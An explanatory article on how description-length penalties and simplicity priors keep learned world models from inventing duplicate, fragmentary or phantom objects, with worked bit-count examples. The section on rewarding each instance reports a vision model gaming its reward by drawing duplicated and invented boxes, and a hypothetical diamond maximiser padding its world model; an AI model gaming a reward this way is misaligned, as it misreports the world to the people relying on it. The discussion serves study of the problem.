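# Simplicity priors and description-length penalties against spurious objects in learned world models

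## What are a learned world model, a spurious object and a description length?

A simplicity prior is a probability distribution over models that gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use such priors, and closely related penalties on description length, to keep a system from explaining its data with more structure than the data support. The theory dates to the 1960s, when Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each related the regularity of data to the length of the shortest program that prints them. Wallace and Boulton, from 1968, and Rissanen, from 1978, developed the idea into practical statistical methods. The idea matters for any system that learns what the world contains, because such a system must determine how many objects there are, and many learning methods arrive at too many.

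### World models and their objects

A world model is a learned representation of what the world contains and how it changes, which a system uses to predict and plan. Definitions vary. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, while the survey *World Models* (2026) ties the term to dynamics. The broader definition fits better here because a wrong count of objects is an error about the state, regardless of how the state then changes. In the usual notation, the world has a state s at each moment, and an agent's action a leads to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The agent never sees s, only an observation that depends on it, so the model has to infer how many objects there are.

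An object here is something a world model represents as a separate thing with its own state, such as a position and a shape. A kind is a type of object, such as "cup", and an instance is one object of that type. Many current systems store objects in slots, vectors of numbers that are each meant to hold one object.

If a table has two cups on it and a world model represents three, the extra cup is a spurious object. Either nothing in the world corresponds to it, or the model has duplicated a real cup or split one in two.

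If nothing corresponds to it, the model has invented an object, perhaps out of a shadow. *MEND* (2026), a method for catching errors in a world model's predictions, treats as a hallucination any predicted state that could not follow from the current one, and an object appearing from nowhere is one of its examples. Errors of this sort are common in current systems. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, had two annotators label 761 videos of robots at work, all of them the output of five video generators. Objects duplicated, appeared from nowhere or vanished in 12.6% of the videos from the best generator and 56.2% of those from the worst. (These figures include vanishing, which is the opposite mistake, so the rate of surplus objects alone is somewhat lower.)

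A duplicate is a second entry for a cup the model has already represented. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) describes how duplicates arise in image models where the number of slots is fixed in advance. Several slots still represent the same object after the step that should have separated the image into objects.

The remaining error is counting part of an object as a whole object, such as recording a cup's handle as a separate cup. In *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*, Moon, Seong and Heo (2026) show a video model that splits a single car across two slots.

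Fragments are harder to define than the other errors because an object's parts are real too. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* that a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or many small surfaces, and that training a model to reconstruct images does not single out any of these. They built two models with separate levels for objects and parts, and neither located more than about 2.2% of the parts that human annotators had marked. A handle may be a useful object for a robot that has to grip it, but it becomes spurious when the model counts it as the wrong kind of object, such as an extra cup.

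### Codes and priors

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code. The code is a prefix code, meaning that no code word is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where one word stops. A good code gives short words to common events and uses about −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, and about twenty for one in a million.

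By Kraft's inequality, a prefix code with word lengths L(x) exists if and only if the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all x is at most 1. The weights 2^(−L(x)) can therefore be treated as probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution P gives valid code lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald keeps only the lengths of the code words, because the theory doesn't depend on the actual strings.

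So every code for models corresponds to a prior over them, and vice versa, which means that choosing a code also chooses a prior, intentionally or not. For instance, Grünwald's simplest code for the positive integers uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the number k. If we encode the number of cups in a world model this way, two cups take 3 bits and three take about 4.2, which correspond to prior probabilities of 1/8 and 1/18.

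Few strings have short descriptions, so finding one is informative. Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 bits. One that repeats 0001 throughout needs only a one-line program. For a string of fair coin tosses, a code fixed before seeing the string has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits. The code must be fixed in advance because, after seeing any string, someone can always devise a code that gives it the code word "1".

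### The two-part code

A two-part code first states a model M and then states the data D with the model's help. Its total length is

L(M) + L(D | M).

The basic minimum description length (MDL) rule is to choose the model for which this sum is smallest. A more elaborate model lengthens the first part, while a better fit shortens the second because fewer errors remain to write down.

If the model assigns probabilities to data, L(D | M) is −log₂ P(D | M). The code for models corresponds to some prior P(M), so L(M) is −log₂ P(M). Adding the two gives

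L(M) + L(D | M) = −log₂ [P(M) × P(D | M)].

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the model with the shortest total description is the one with the greatest product of prior and likelihood. By Bayes's theorem, this model also has the greatest posterior probability.

As an invented example, suppose the two-cup model of the table takes 60 bits to state and leaves 900 bits of image detail to write out, while the three-cup model takes 80 bits and leaves 892. The totals are 960 and 972. The third cup saves 8 bits of image detail but adds 20 bits to the model, so the rule favors the two-cup model by 12 bits, or odds of 4,096 to 1.

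If we had chosen a model by fit alone, we would have picked the one with three cups. In *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy point out that the best parabola always fits at least as well as the best straight line, and that a polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass through any N points. Likewise, a three-cup model can place its extra cup exactly behind a real one and match the two-cup model pixel for pixel, so its best fit is never worse.

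When the candidate models can be listed, the model with the shortest code is also the one with the highest posterior probability. Positions and sizes are continuous, however, so the code can state them only to finite precision. Simply choosing the peak of the posterior density can mislead, because the peak moves if one describes a cup by its area instead of its radius. Dowe and colleagues defend minimum message length, Wallace's version of the two-part code. Its strict form avoids this dependence but is intractable outside special cases, so in practice people use approximations.

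Most learned world models are neural networks, and the same sum applies to them. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, note that L(D | M) is then the cross-entropy loss that ordinary training already minimises. They measured L(M) by encoding the network's units, connections and weights, with each weight written as a fraction. In this code a weight of 1/10 has a shorter description than 1117/50,000, although 1117/50,000 is the smaller number. They took networks that solved small formal languages perfectly and altered them with a genetic algorithm, which searches by random mutation and selection. On matching parentheses, the networks selected under MDL had a test loss 0.1% above the theoretical optimum, compared with 7.5% and 10.7% under the two standard penalties on the size of weights. The experiment shows that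 penalising large weights is a poor substitute for penalising long descriptions, though it used toy tasks much simpler than scenes with cups in them. L(M) also has no gradient, so ordinary training cannot minimise it directly.

For a world model, the first part of the code has to describe the objects in the scene as well as the network. The number of bits each object adds is calculated separately. Some methods also multiply L(M) by a factor λ to make the penalty stronger or weaker, and choosing λ is another separate calculation.

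### The penalty inside model evidence

A two-part code commits itself to one value for every unknown quantity. Bayesian model comparison averages over the unknowns. Let M now stand for a family of models, such as "two cups somewhere on the table", and let θ stand for what the family leaves open, such as where the cups are. The model evidence, or marginal likelihood, is

P(D | M) = Σ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M),

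with the sum running over all values of θ, or an integral in its place where θ is continuous. A flexible family can produce many different data sets. Its probabilities still have to add up to 1, so it gives each of those data sets less. Flexibility therefore lowers the evidence with no separate penalty term, an effect that usually goes by the name of the Bayesian Occam's razor.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, introduces the subject with a problem of counting objects. A picture shows a tree with either one box or two behind its trunk. A piece of box sticks out on each side, and the pieces match in colour and height. If every box has one of 16 colours and one of 16 heights, all equally likely, the pieces would match with probability 1/256 if there were two boxes, but are certain to match if there is only one. The evidence therefore favours one box by a factor of 256,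 or 8 bits, even for someone who thought one and two equally likely beforehand.

Motion makes the result more decisive. If each box moves left, moves right or stays put with equal probability in each frame of a video, every frame in which the two pieces move together multiplies the factor by three. Ten such frames multiply it by about 59,000.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2000), in *Occam's Razor*, measure a model's complexity by the functions it expresses rather than by counting its symbols or parameters. They use this measure to explain why Bayesian methods sometimes favour very large models. A parameter that affects no prediction leaves the Bayesian evidence unchanged, but it adds its full encoded length to a code that writes out every parameter.

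Adding a spurious third cup to the model lowers the evidence if the cup could be anywhere on the table, because the camera would have seen it in most positions. Adding one inside a cupboard that nobody opens changes no prediction, so it leaves the evidence unchanged. Only a prior or a code that counts objects penalizes that cup.

The evidence also depends heavily on what the modeller assumed about the unknowns. With 256 possible colours instead of 16, the same still picture favours one box by a factor of 4,096. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) accepts that the evidence has Occam's razor built in, but warns that it is sensitive to the prior and can itself overfit. Refined forms of MDL replace the two parts with a single code for a whole family of models. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos,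 2019) presents the modern theory as an extension of both penalised likelihood and Bayesian inference.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

This leaves open which code to use for the models. Grünwald regards that as the weak point of the two-part version, because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. The most general remedy is to use a programming language as the code. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The Solomonoff prior weights each hypothesis in proportion to 2^(−length), where length is that of the shortest program that generates it, so each additional bit halves the weight.

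The result seems to depend on the language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that K_A(x) and K_B(x) differ by at most c bits, whatever x is. To prove this, we can write an interpreter for B in A and put it in front of any program in B. The combination is a program in A that is longer by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with A and B swapped.

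How reassuring this is depends on the amount of data. With a long enough record, a fixed number of bits hardly matters. But the two-cup model above won by 12 bits, and an interpreter for one language in another is usually far longer than that. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves that for any finite set of hypotheses that agree with the data so far, and any ordering of them, some universal language ranks them in that order. It also argues that no language is privileged, since each is the simplest by its own measure. The proof relies on languages with the answer built in, such as one in which the shortest program means "three cups". Nobody would pick such a language in good faith, but ruling it out takes prior knowledge about tables and cups, which the theorem doesn't provide.

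Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the shortest program for every string. Grünwald advises using knowledge of the domain to choose a narrower code in which the shortest description can always be computed. Such a code will miss some regularities. For the table, the designer chooses a code with words for kinds, positions and counts before looking at the picture.

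## Why does an objective that rewards many instances produce objects that are not there?

A code with words for kinds, positions and counts keeps a spurious cup out of a world model only if the learning objective includes the length of the description. Many objectives omit it. Some reward only fit to the data, some reward recurring patterns, and some reward each instance of a chosen kind. All three types can fill a model with surplus objects, but the mechanisms and remedies differ.

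### Fit alone

The clearest analysis of overcounting comes from mixture models, in which each data point comes from one of G components. If the data are points that a depth camera records on the table, each component can stand for one cup, and G is the number of cups. The model gives a point y the probability density

p(y) = η₁ f(y | θ₁) + … + η_G f(y | θ_G),

where θ_g describes component g, for instance its position and width, and the weights η_g add up to 1.

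Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, point out that any mixture with G components is also a mixture with G + 1. We can add a component with weight zero, or replace one component with two identical ones that share its weight. Neither change alters p(y) anywhere. So if L*(G) is the highest log-likelihood that G components can reach, then

L*(G + 1) ≥ L*(G).

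Adding a component to a mixture model never worsens the best fit, because the new component can sit exactly on top of an existing one, and noise often lets it improve the fit. Suppose all the points come from a single Gaussian, or bell curve, with a known width of 1. In about half of large samples, the points spread slightly more widely than that, and two Gaussians of the same width placed slightly apart fit them better than one.

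Polyanskiy and Wu (2020), in *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models*, use a general test for whether another component helps. If a new component at θ takes a tiny share of the weight from the existing ones, the log-likelihood per data point changes at the rate D(θ) − 1, where

D(θ) = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ | θ) / p(xᵢ).

Adding a component at position θ improves the fit whenever D(θ) exceeds 1, so the gains stop only when D(θ) is at most 1 everywhere. For Gaussians of fixed width on a line, this happens with at most n components, where n is the number of data points. Polyanskiy and Wu proved that for typical samples it happens much sooner, at some multiple of log n.

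Han, Shen and Wu (2026) later proved a stronger result in *Self-regularization and structural adaptation of NPMLE for Gaussian mixture models*. If the data come from a fixed, finite number of components, the number of components in the best fit stays bounded however large the sample grows. The theorem holds in any number of dimensions, for Gaussians of fixed width with centres in a bounded region.

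So fit alone doesn't always push the count up to the designer's limit. But the theorem's bound need not equal the true number, and once extra instances stop improving the fit, a model with duplicates fits exactly as well as one without them. If an image model starts with ten slots and the table has two cups, training on fit does nothing to empty the other eight.

The result also depends on the fixed width. When the widths are free, two components are enough to make the likelihood infinite, as *Moment-based Uniform Deviation Bounds for k-means and Friends* (2013) explains. One broad Gaussian covers all the data, and the other sits exactly on a single data point and shrinks. If the narrow one has weight 0.01 and width σ, the density at its point is at least 0.01/(σ√(2π)). Once σ is small, each further halving adds about one bit to the log-likelihood and costs almost nothing at the other points.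 (Real cameras record positions to finite precision, which caps the gain.)

*A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) traces this observation to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956 and Day in 1969. It adds that the usual fitting algorithm, expectation–maximisation, moves towards such a solution very quickly once it gets near one. Statisticians also describe milder cases as spurious maxima, where a tiny component yields a high but finite likelihood and has little practical use.

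Celeux and colleagues give an example of surplus components. They fitted three and then four components to a standard set of enzyme measurements, using two priors on the weights. Under one prior, the largest component, with weight 0.61, split into two with weights 0.38 and 0.23. Under the other, a new component with weight 0.012 appeared and covered the largest measurements. The fitted curves were very similar, so there was little basis in the data for choosing among them. In a world model, the split would correspond to counting one cup as two, and the tiny component might correspond to inferring a cup from a few stray points.

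The problem gets worse when the components have the wrong shape, as when a model describes real cups with Gaussian blobs. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) considers a Bayesian mixture of at most ten Gaussians fitted to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian. The paper predicts that the posterior will settle on exactly ten components, because each additional Gaussian corrects a little more of the mismatch.

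A modest penalty doesn't prevent spurious objects. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty of (v/2) log₂ n bits for a component with v parameters, where n is the number of data points. Celeux and colleagues report that on real data it tends to choose a large number of components, sometimes the largest number considered. Suppose a component has three parameters and corrects a mismatch of 0.01 bits per data point. With 1,000 points, it shortens the data's description by 10 bits but adds a penalty of about 15, so it is left out. With 10,000 points, it shortens the description by 100 bits and the penalty is about 20, so it is added. More data can therefore add objects to a model that represents a cup slightly inaccurately.

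Methods that break data into parts have the same problem. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a data matrix V by a product WH, where W holds r parts and H holds the amount of each part in each data point. Squires, Prügel Bennett and Niranjan (2019), in *Minimum description length as an objective function for non-negative matrix factorization*, note that the fit keeps improving as r grows. One of their data sets has 2,429 face images of 361 pixels each, and 361 parts are enough to reproduce every image perfectly, noise included. To prevent this, they minimise the length of the two-part code, L(W) + L(H) + L(E), where E is the matrix of remaining errors.

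### Rewarding recurrence

Frequent-pattern mining searches for sets of items that occur together in at least a chosen number of records, such as milk and bread in a shop's baskets. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2007), in *Frequent pattern mining*, explain why it tends to return far too many results. Any basket that contains milk, bread and butter also contains milk and bread, so every subset of a frequent set is frequent too. A frequent set of n items therefore has 2ⁿ − 1 frequent non-empty subsets, counting itself, which is 7 for three items and 1,048,575 for twenty.

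A world model that accepted objects because they recur would overcount in the same way. A cup's handle appears in at least as many video frames as the whole cup does, and so does the handle together with the rim. A cup with ten distinguishable parts would yield 1,023 candidate objects, all of them present in the scene, but 1,022 of them only fragments of the cup.

Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes (2010), in *KRIMP*, attribute this explosion to judging each set without regard to the sets already in the results. Their algorithm, Krimp, judges a set by whether it shortens a description of the whole database. The description is a two-part code, made up of a table that gives each chosen set a code word and the database written in those code words. Krimp starts with a table of single items and tries the candidates one at a time, most frequent first. It keeps a candidate only if the total number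 of bits falls. It can then remove older sets that now save fewer bits than their table entries take up.

Their small example has eight baskets. Five contain A, B and C, one contains A and B, one contains only A, and one contains only B. All seven non-empty subsets of {A, B, C} therefore occur in at least one basket. With code words for single items only, the code table and the encoded baskets together take about 39 bits. Adding code words for {A, B} and {A, B, C} reduces the total to 33. Removing the one for {A, B} then lengthens the encoded baskets from 12.4 bits to 12.9 but shortens the table by about 7, for a total of 26. Although {A, B} occurs in six of the eight baskets, giving it a code word shortens the encoded baskets by only half a bit once {A, B, C} has one.

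On real data, Krimp greatly reduced the number of sets. The Mushroom database has 8,124 records, in which 5,574,930,437 sets of items occur at least once. Krimp kept 442 of them, besides the single items, and the full description took 20.6% of the bits needed when using single items alone. In Adult, a database of 48,842 records, it kept 1,303 sets out of about 58 million. Vreeken and colleagues ran it on 27 databases, and the largest reduction in the number of sets was about seven orders of magnitude. Krimp shortened the description much less when the data had little structure. On a database of retail purchases, it kept 6,264 sets and shortened the description by only 2.3%.

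They also tested whether the chosen sets reflect real structure by shuffling three databases 1,000 times each. The shuffling preserved the size of every record and the frequency of every item but broke up the combinations. The real data always compressed better than the shuffled data. For the Nursery database, the description was 45.5% as long as one using only single items, compared with an average of 77.5% for the shuffled versions.

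But Krimp kept an average of 849 sets in the shuffled Nursery data, compared with 260 in the real data, probably because the single-item code is wasteful. That code reserves code words for records that can't occur, such as one that lists the same item twice, so even accidental combinations can improve on it. Whether a compression test rejects accidental combinations thus depends on the quality of the code it starts from.

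Compression also limits how many patterns are chosen more than which ones. On five databases, Vreeken and colleagues removed every pattern Krimp had chosen and reran Krimp on the remaining candidates. The relative description length rose by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

### Rewarding each instance

Suppose a system earns reward for every diamond, or every person, in its model of the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a world model that lists atoms, with a utility function that counts the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Even if the designers have settled what "diamond" refers to, they must still decide whether the reward may influence how the model is learned. If it may, the system can raise its score by adding atoms to the list, which is much easier than making diamonds.

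Something close to this has happened in training vision models. *VLM-R1* (2025) describes a model that received a list of object names and had to draw a labelled box around each matching object in an image. Its reward was mean average precision, a standard score that compares the boxes with human annotations. The scoring software ignored any category that was absent from the image, and the lists included some absent categories by design, so drawing a box around a nonexistent object of such a category did not lower the reward. During training, the outputs grew longer and filled up with duplicated and invented boxes.

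The developers fixed this by multiplying the reward by min(1, true number of objects / number of boxes). If an image contains 3 objects and the model draws 12 boxes, the reward falls to a quarter. They measured the effect on photographs from COCO, a common benchmark, scoring all 80 of its categories:

| Training | Mean average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 |
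| Reward without the count factor | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 |
| Reward with the count factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 |

Precision is the percentage of boxes that are correct, and recall is the percentage of real objects that get a box. Training without the factor left the model worse than before on all three measures. With the factor, the model drew fewer wrong boxes and found more of the real objects.

Computing the factor requires the true number of objects, which human annotators supplied. A world model learning from raw video has no such number to divide by, so its penalty for objects has to come from the description-length code or the prior.

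A penalty can also be too strong. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model on crowded scenes with a reward of −(missed objects + α × spurious objects). The model tends to find too few objects in such scenes, and the paper reports that stronger penalties on spurious ones worked less well.

### Weighing a reward against a charge

A simple acceptance rule makes the conflict between reward and penalty easier to see. It is an illustration, not a method from the literature. Suppose a learner chooses the model M that minimises

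L(D | M) + λL(M) − R(M),

where λ is the prior strength and R(M) is the reward expressed in bits, so that each bit of reward doubles a model's odds. Consider adding one object. Let g be the number of bits it saves in describing the data, c the number it adds to the description of the model, and r the reward it brings. The total changes by λc − g − r, so the object enters when

g + r > λc.

Take an object with g = 15 and c = 24, where the 24 bits cover its kind, position and other properties. At λ = 1 and with no reward, it stays out of the model because 15 is less than 24. With a reward of 12 bits, it enters because 15 + 12 = 27 is more than 24, even though the evidence for it is the same.

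The designer might respond by raising λ to 1.5. The object now has to overcome a charge of 36 bits, so with the reward it enters only if g exceeds 24. That is exactly the threshold it faced at λ = 1 with no reward, so the stronger penalty cancels the reward perfectly. For objects with other charges it does not:

| Charge c | Saving needed at λ = 1 without reward | Saving needed at λ = 1.5 with r = 12 |
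|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | more than 8 | more than 0 |
| 10 bits | more than 10 | more than 3 |
| 24 bits | more than 24 | more than 24 |
| 40 bits | more than 40 | more than 48 |

The objective adds an object that takes 10 bits to describe once it saves more than 3 bits, although it should have to save more than 10. If an object takes fewer than 8 bits, the objective adds it even when it saves nothing, and keeps adding more like it without limit. It makes the opposite error with objects that take many bits to describe. An object that takes 40 bits and saves 45 belongs in the model, but the stronger penalty excludes it.

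Raising λ further corrects the error for small objects but creates one for larger objects. To cancel the reward for 10-bit objects, λ would have to be 2.2, and then a 24-bit object would have to save more than 40.8 bits. The extra penalty on an object, (λ − 1)c, grows with the number of bits c needed to add it, while the reward r is fixed. The two are equal only when c = r/(λ − 1), so a single λ can cancel the reward for every object only if all objects need the same number of bits. In practice that number varies a lot. Once a model contains a full description of one cup, a second cup of the same kind may need few extra bits, so the reward does the most damage by encouraging copies.

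### Forming beliefs first and counting afterwards

The designer could cancel the reward exactly by adding r to each object's penalty, but leaving reward out of inference has the same effect and is simpler. The system first works out how probable each model is from the prior and the data. It then counts the diamonds in each model, weights the counts by those probabilities, and chooses an action.

Arbital's hypothetical diamond maximiser assigns prior probabilities to possible universes made of atoms, updates those probabilities on what it observes, and then computes the expected number of diamonds for each action.

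For the object with g = 15 and c = 24, the order makes a large difference. On the evidence alone, the model with the object is 9 bits worse than the model without it, so the odds against the object are 512 to 1 and its probability is about 0.2%. If the object is a diamond, it adds about 0.002 to the expected count, whatever reward a diamond brings. With 12 bits of reward inside the inference, the model with the object is 3 bits better, and the object's apparent probability rises to about 89%.

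Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same distortion when they treated choosing actions as an inference problem. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the approach, which adds an artificial variable for success at each step, with a probability that increases exponentially with reward. The method conditions on success and infers which actions would have led to it. Unless something prevents it, the same calculation also changes the model's predictions of how the world responds to those actions.

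For example, suppose digging in a certain spot has a 1% chance of turning up a diamond, and a diamond is worth 12 bits more reward than finding nothing. Conditioning on success multiplies the odds of a diamond by 4,096, so a diamond appears about 98% likely. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes this as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. An agent that plans with these beliefs takes large risks for a small chance of high reward.

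The usual correction is to let inference change only the probabilities of actions and to keep the probabilities of their outcomes at the values learned from data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents this correction as standard and treats the optimism as an artefact of the mathematics. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses the same constraint and notes that without it, beliefs shift towards high-value states. Both papers deal with what happens next rather than how many objects exist now, but the error has the same form, a probability multiplied by an exponential of reward.

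Keeping reward out of inference removes r from the acceptance rule for every object. At λ = 1, an object is accepted only if including it shortens the encoding of the data by more bits than the object takes to describe, whether that is 10 or 40, and λ doesn't need readjusting when the reward changes. Hypotheses with astronomical counts remain a problem, because they can dominate an expected total even when their probabilities are tiny. Reward also can't be kept out of inference when it is used to train perception, as in *VLM-R1*, which had to repair the reward instead.

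Keeping the reward away from the beliefs also does nothing about the objects that fit alone produces. Without a reward or a penalty, the acceptance rule becomes g > 0, which noise often satisfies. If fitting has already put a third cup on a table that holds two, counting afterwards gives three. Bayesian averaging supplies part of the missing penalty, but none for the cup in the unopened cupboard. The beliefs therefore need a penalty of their own. With λ = 1, that penalty excludes the object that saves 15 bits but takes 24 to describe.

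## How does description length charge for each object?

The 24 bits for that object are a sum of smaller charges, one for each thing the code has to state about it. A code for scenes describes every kind once, for instance the shape of a cup. It then gives the number of instances and, for each one, a pointer to its kind, its position, its attributes and any departures from the kind's pattern. Finally it writes out whatever the objects leave unexplained. For a scene with n instances, the total is

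Σ_k L(kind k) + L(n) + Σ_i [L(pointer i) + L(position i) + L(attributes i) + L(departures i)] + L(remainder).

In the two-part code, the departures and the remainder belong to L(D | M), and everything else belongs to L(M).

### One scene on a grid

In this example, a table is seen from above on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with 16 possible colours. The grid has 4,096 cells, so a position takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Choosing one of four kinds takes 2 bits. Attributes take 10 bits: 4 for one of 16 colours, 3 for one of 8 sizes and 3 for one of 8 orientations. Each instance therefore takes 24 bits, while defining a kind takes 200 bits.

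Encoding the number of instances takes few bits. With the integer code of 2 log₂ n + 1 bits, a third object adds 1.2 bits to the count and an eleventh adds 0.3. A list also wastes bits by encoding an order that the scene doesn't have. Ten objects can be listed in 10! orders that all describe the same scene, so a code for unordered sets saves log₂ 10!, or about 22 of the 240 bits.

Whether an object is worth 24 bits depends on how else the code could describe the same cells. Suppose the code lists each cell that no object explains as an exception, with 12 bits for its position and 4 for its colour. A 30-cell cup would take 480 bits as exceptions. If the cup has a chipped rim, so that three of its cells don't match the kind's pattern, those three remain exceptions, and the object still saves 27 × 16 = 432 bits of exceptions.

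A duplicate placed exactly on top of the cup saves no bits and adds 24, which makes the odds against it about 17 million to 1. Splitting the cup into a body and a handle also lengthens the description, because it replaces one 24-bit entry with two and explains no more cells.

Shadows are harder to keep out of the model. Suppose placing a cup over a dark smudge corrects h exceptions but creates w new ones in cells where the cup's pattern is wrong. This saves 16(h − w) bits on exceptions and adds 24 bits for the cup, so the cup enters the model once h exceeds w by two. A smudge that matches 16 of the cup's 30 cells would therefore be modelled as a cup. The 24 bits give little protection because each exception takes 16. If the code described neighbouring exceptions together at about 4 bits each, h would have to exceed w by seven.

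The cup in the unopened cupboard saves nothing either, and writing it down takes 24 bits, but most of those bits describe unknown details. If the cupboard covers 256 cells, 256 × 1,024 = 2^18 different hidden cups would fit equally well. Together they are 2^18 times as probable as any one of them. The claim that there is a cup somewhere in the cupboard therefore has a penalty of only 24 − 18 = 6 bits, plus about one for the count. The bits for position and attributes penalise detailed claims about a hidden object much more than the claim that it exists.

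### When is a new kind worth defining?

Suppose some of the objects are mugs, and the code can describe a mug only as a cup plus 40 bits of differences. Defining a separate kind for mugs takes 200 bits but saves those 40 bits on each mug. With n mugs, the new kind shortens the description when 40n > 200, which requires at least six mugs. If the saving were 10 bits per mug, it would require at least 21, and if it were 100 bits, at least three.

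A fifth kind also lengthens the pointers of all the other objects, from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.3. In a scene with 100 objects, this adds 32 bits. The total is then 232 bits, slightly less than the 240 that six mugs save.

Bienenstock, Geman and Potter, in *Compositionality, MDL Priors, and Object Recognition*, analyse this trade-off in black-and-white images. A simple code lists the position of every black pixel. A richer code also labels each entry as a single pixel, a horizontal pair or a vertical pair. On a 64 by 64 image, the richer code uses 27.2 bits to list two neighbouring black pixels separately and 13.6 bits to list them as a pair. Bienenstock and colleagues call this saving the binding energy of the pair.

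But the richer code also has to label every isolated pixel, which adds 1.6 bits per pixel. The simple code needs 24 bits for two pixels, so coding them as a pair saves about 10.4 bits. The labels therefore shorten the description only if there are fewer than about 6.6 isolated pixels for each pair. If pairs are rarer, the shortest description has no kind for them, even though some pairs exist.

The result also depends on what the system counts as an instance. *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) represents concepts as directions in a vector space and accepts a new direction only if it reduces the total error over all experiences by more than a fixed penalty. In one example, a single experience leaves an error of 4, below the penalty, and two imagined copies of it raise the total to 12, above the penalty. Amornbunchornvej presents this as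 one way imagination contributes to learning, but it could also produce spurious kinds. Two mugs save 80 bits, too few to justify a kind of their own, but a system that replayed each mug three times and counted every replay would record a saving of 240 bits.

### Merging parts into wholes

The code described so far is given the kinds of object in advance. *Vouw* (Faas and van Leeuwen, 2019) finds them by merging patterns. It starts by treating every cell of a grid as a separate object. It then repeatedly takes the two patterns whose merger would shorten the total description most and replaces their joint occurrences with a single larger pattern. It stops when no merger would shorten the description.

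In one illustration, a grid of 32 by 24 grey values contains four copies of the letter I, each covering 35 cells. Listing all 768 values at 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits. Describing the letter once and giving its four positions saves about 800 bits, minus the bits needed for the letter's outline.

They tested the algorithm on noisy grids with planted patterns. On grids of 1,024 by 1,024 cells with patterns covering 5% of the area, the algorithm found 98% of the pattern cells, and 97% of the cells it assigned to patterns were correct. A faster version that made many mergers at a time was correct for only 84% of the cells it assigned. The algorithm was more likely to miss patterns with few copies, and on larger grids a pattern needed more copies to be found.

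Merging can hide objects as well as find them. Suppose the table has 14 cups, 12 of which stand on saucers of the same colour. Each of the three codes below describes the scene correctly:

| Code | Kinds | Instances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups and saucers separate | 2 × 200 = 400 bits | 26 × 24 = 624 bits | 1,024 bits |
| Cup-with-saucer as one solid pattern | 200 + 400 = 600 bits | 14 × 24 = 336 bits | 936 bits |
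| Cup-with-saucer built from pointers to cup and saucer | 400 + 16 = 416 bits | 14 × 24 = 336 bits | 752 bits |

The 16 bits in the last row are two pointers and a relative position. If the code doesn't allow kinds to point to other kinds, the shortest description uses the solid pattern. A program that counts instances of "cup" in that description will find two cups, although the table has 14. Allowing pointers makes the description shorter, and a program that follows them finds all 14.

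Merging, if taken to its limit, produces a single pattern equal to the whole grid. Faas and van Leeuwen's algorithm stopped well before that in their tests, but with a more powerful code, the shortest description can consist of that single pattern.

### Why a universal code finds a single object

Modular induction is a proposal for learning a world model made of separate parts that people could recognise and inspect. It is a theoretical exercise that leaves out change over time, assumes the system can observe the entire state of the world, and searches all possible descriptions by brute force.

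Its simplest version works on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to local rules. It considers only patterns that stay the same, such as the beehive, a ring of six live cells. The code stores each repeated pattern once, as a prototype with a width, a height and a list of cells, and replaces every copy with a pointer and coordinates. Prototypes can point to smaller prototypes, and the top-level prototype describes the whole grid. Since a finite grid has a finite number of such descriptions, a program could in principle check them all and keep the shortest.

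On a 64 by 64 grid, listing a beehive's six live cells takes 6 × 12 = 72 bits. A prototype for the beehive takes about 22 bits, with 12 for the cells of a 3 by 4 box and perhaps 10 for its width and height, and each copy takes another 14. Using a prototype therefore shortens the code even if the beehive appears only once, from 72 bits to about 36.

This only works for exact copies. A tail can join a beehive in four ways, not counting rotations, and the code treats the results as four different kinds. It cannot represent a category such as "spaceship", which covers any pattern that moves and returns to its original shape. No two oak trees match atom for atom, so the code would never have a kind for oak trees either.

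For inexact copies, the proposal uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, so it is small when y is easy to turn into x. A kind with prototype P and instances I₁, I₂ and so on adds

K(P) + Σ_i [K(I_i | P) + c_i]

bits, where c_i covers the position and other bookkeeping for instance i. The term K(I_i | P) is the charge for departures from the pattern. Without it, the code could count the whole world as an instance of anything and describe it in almost no bits.

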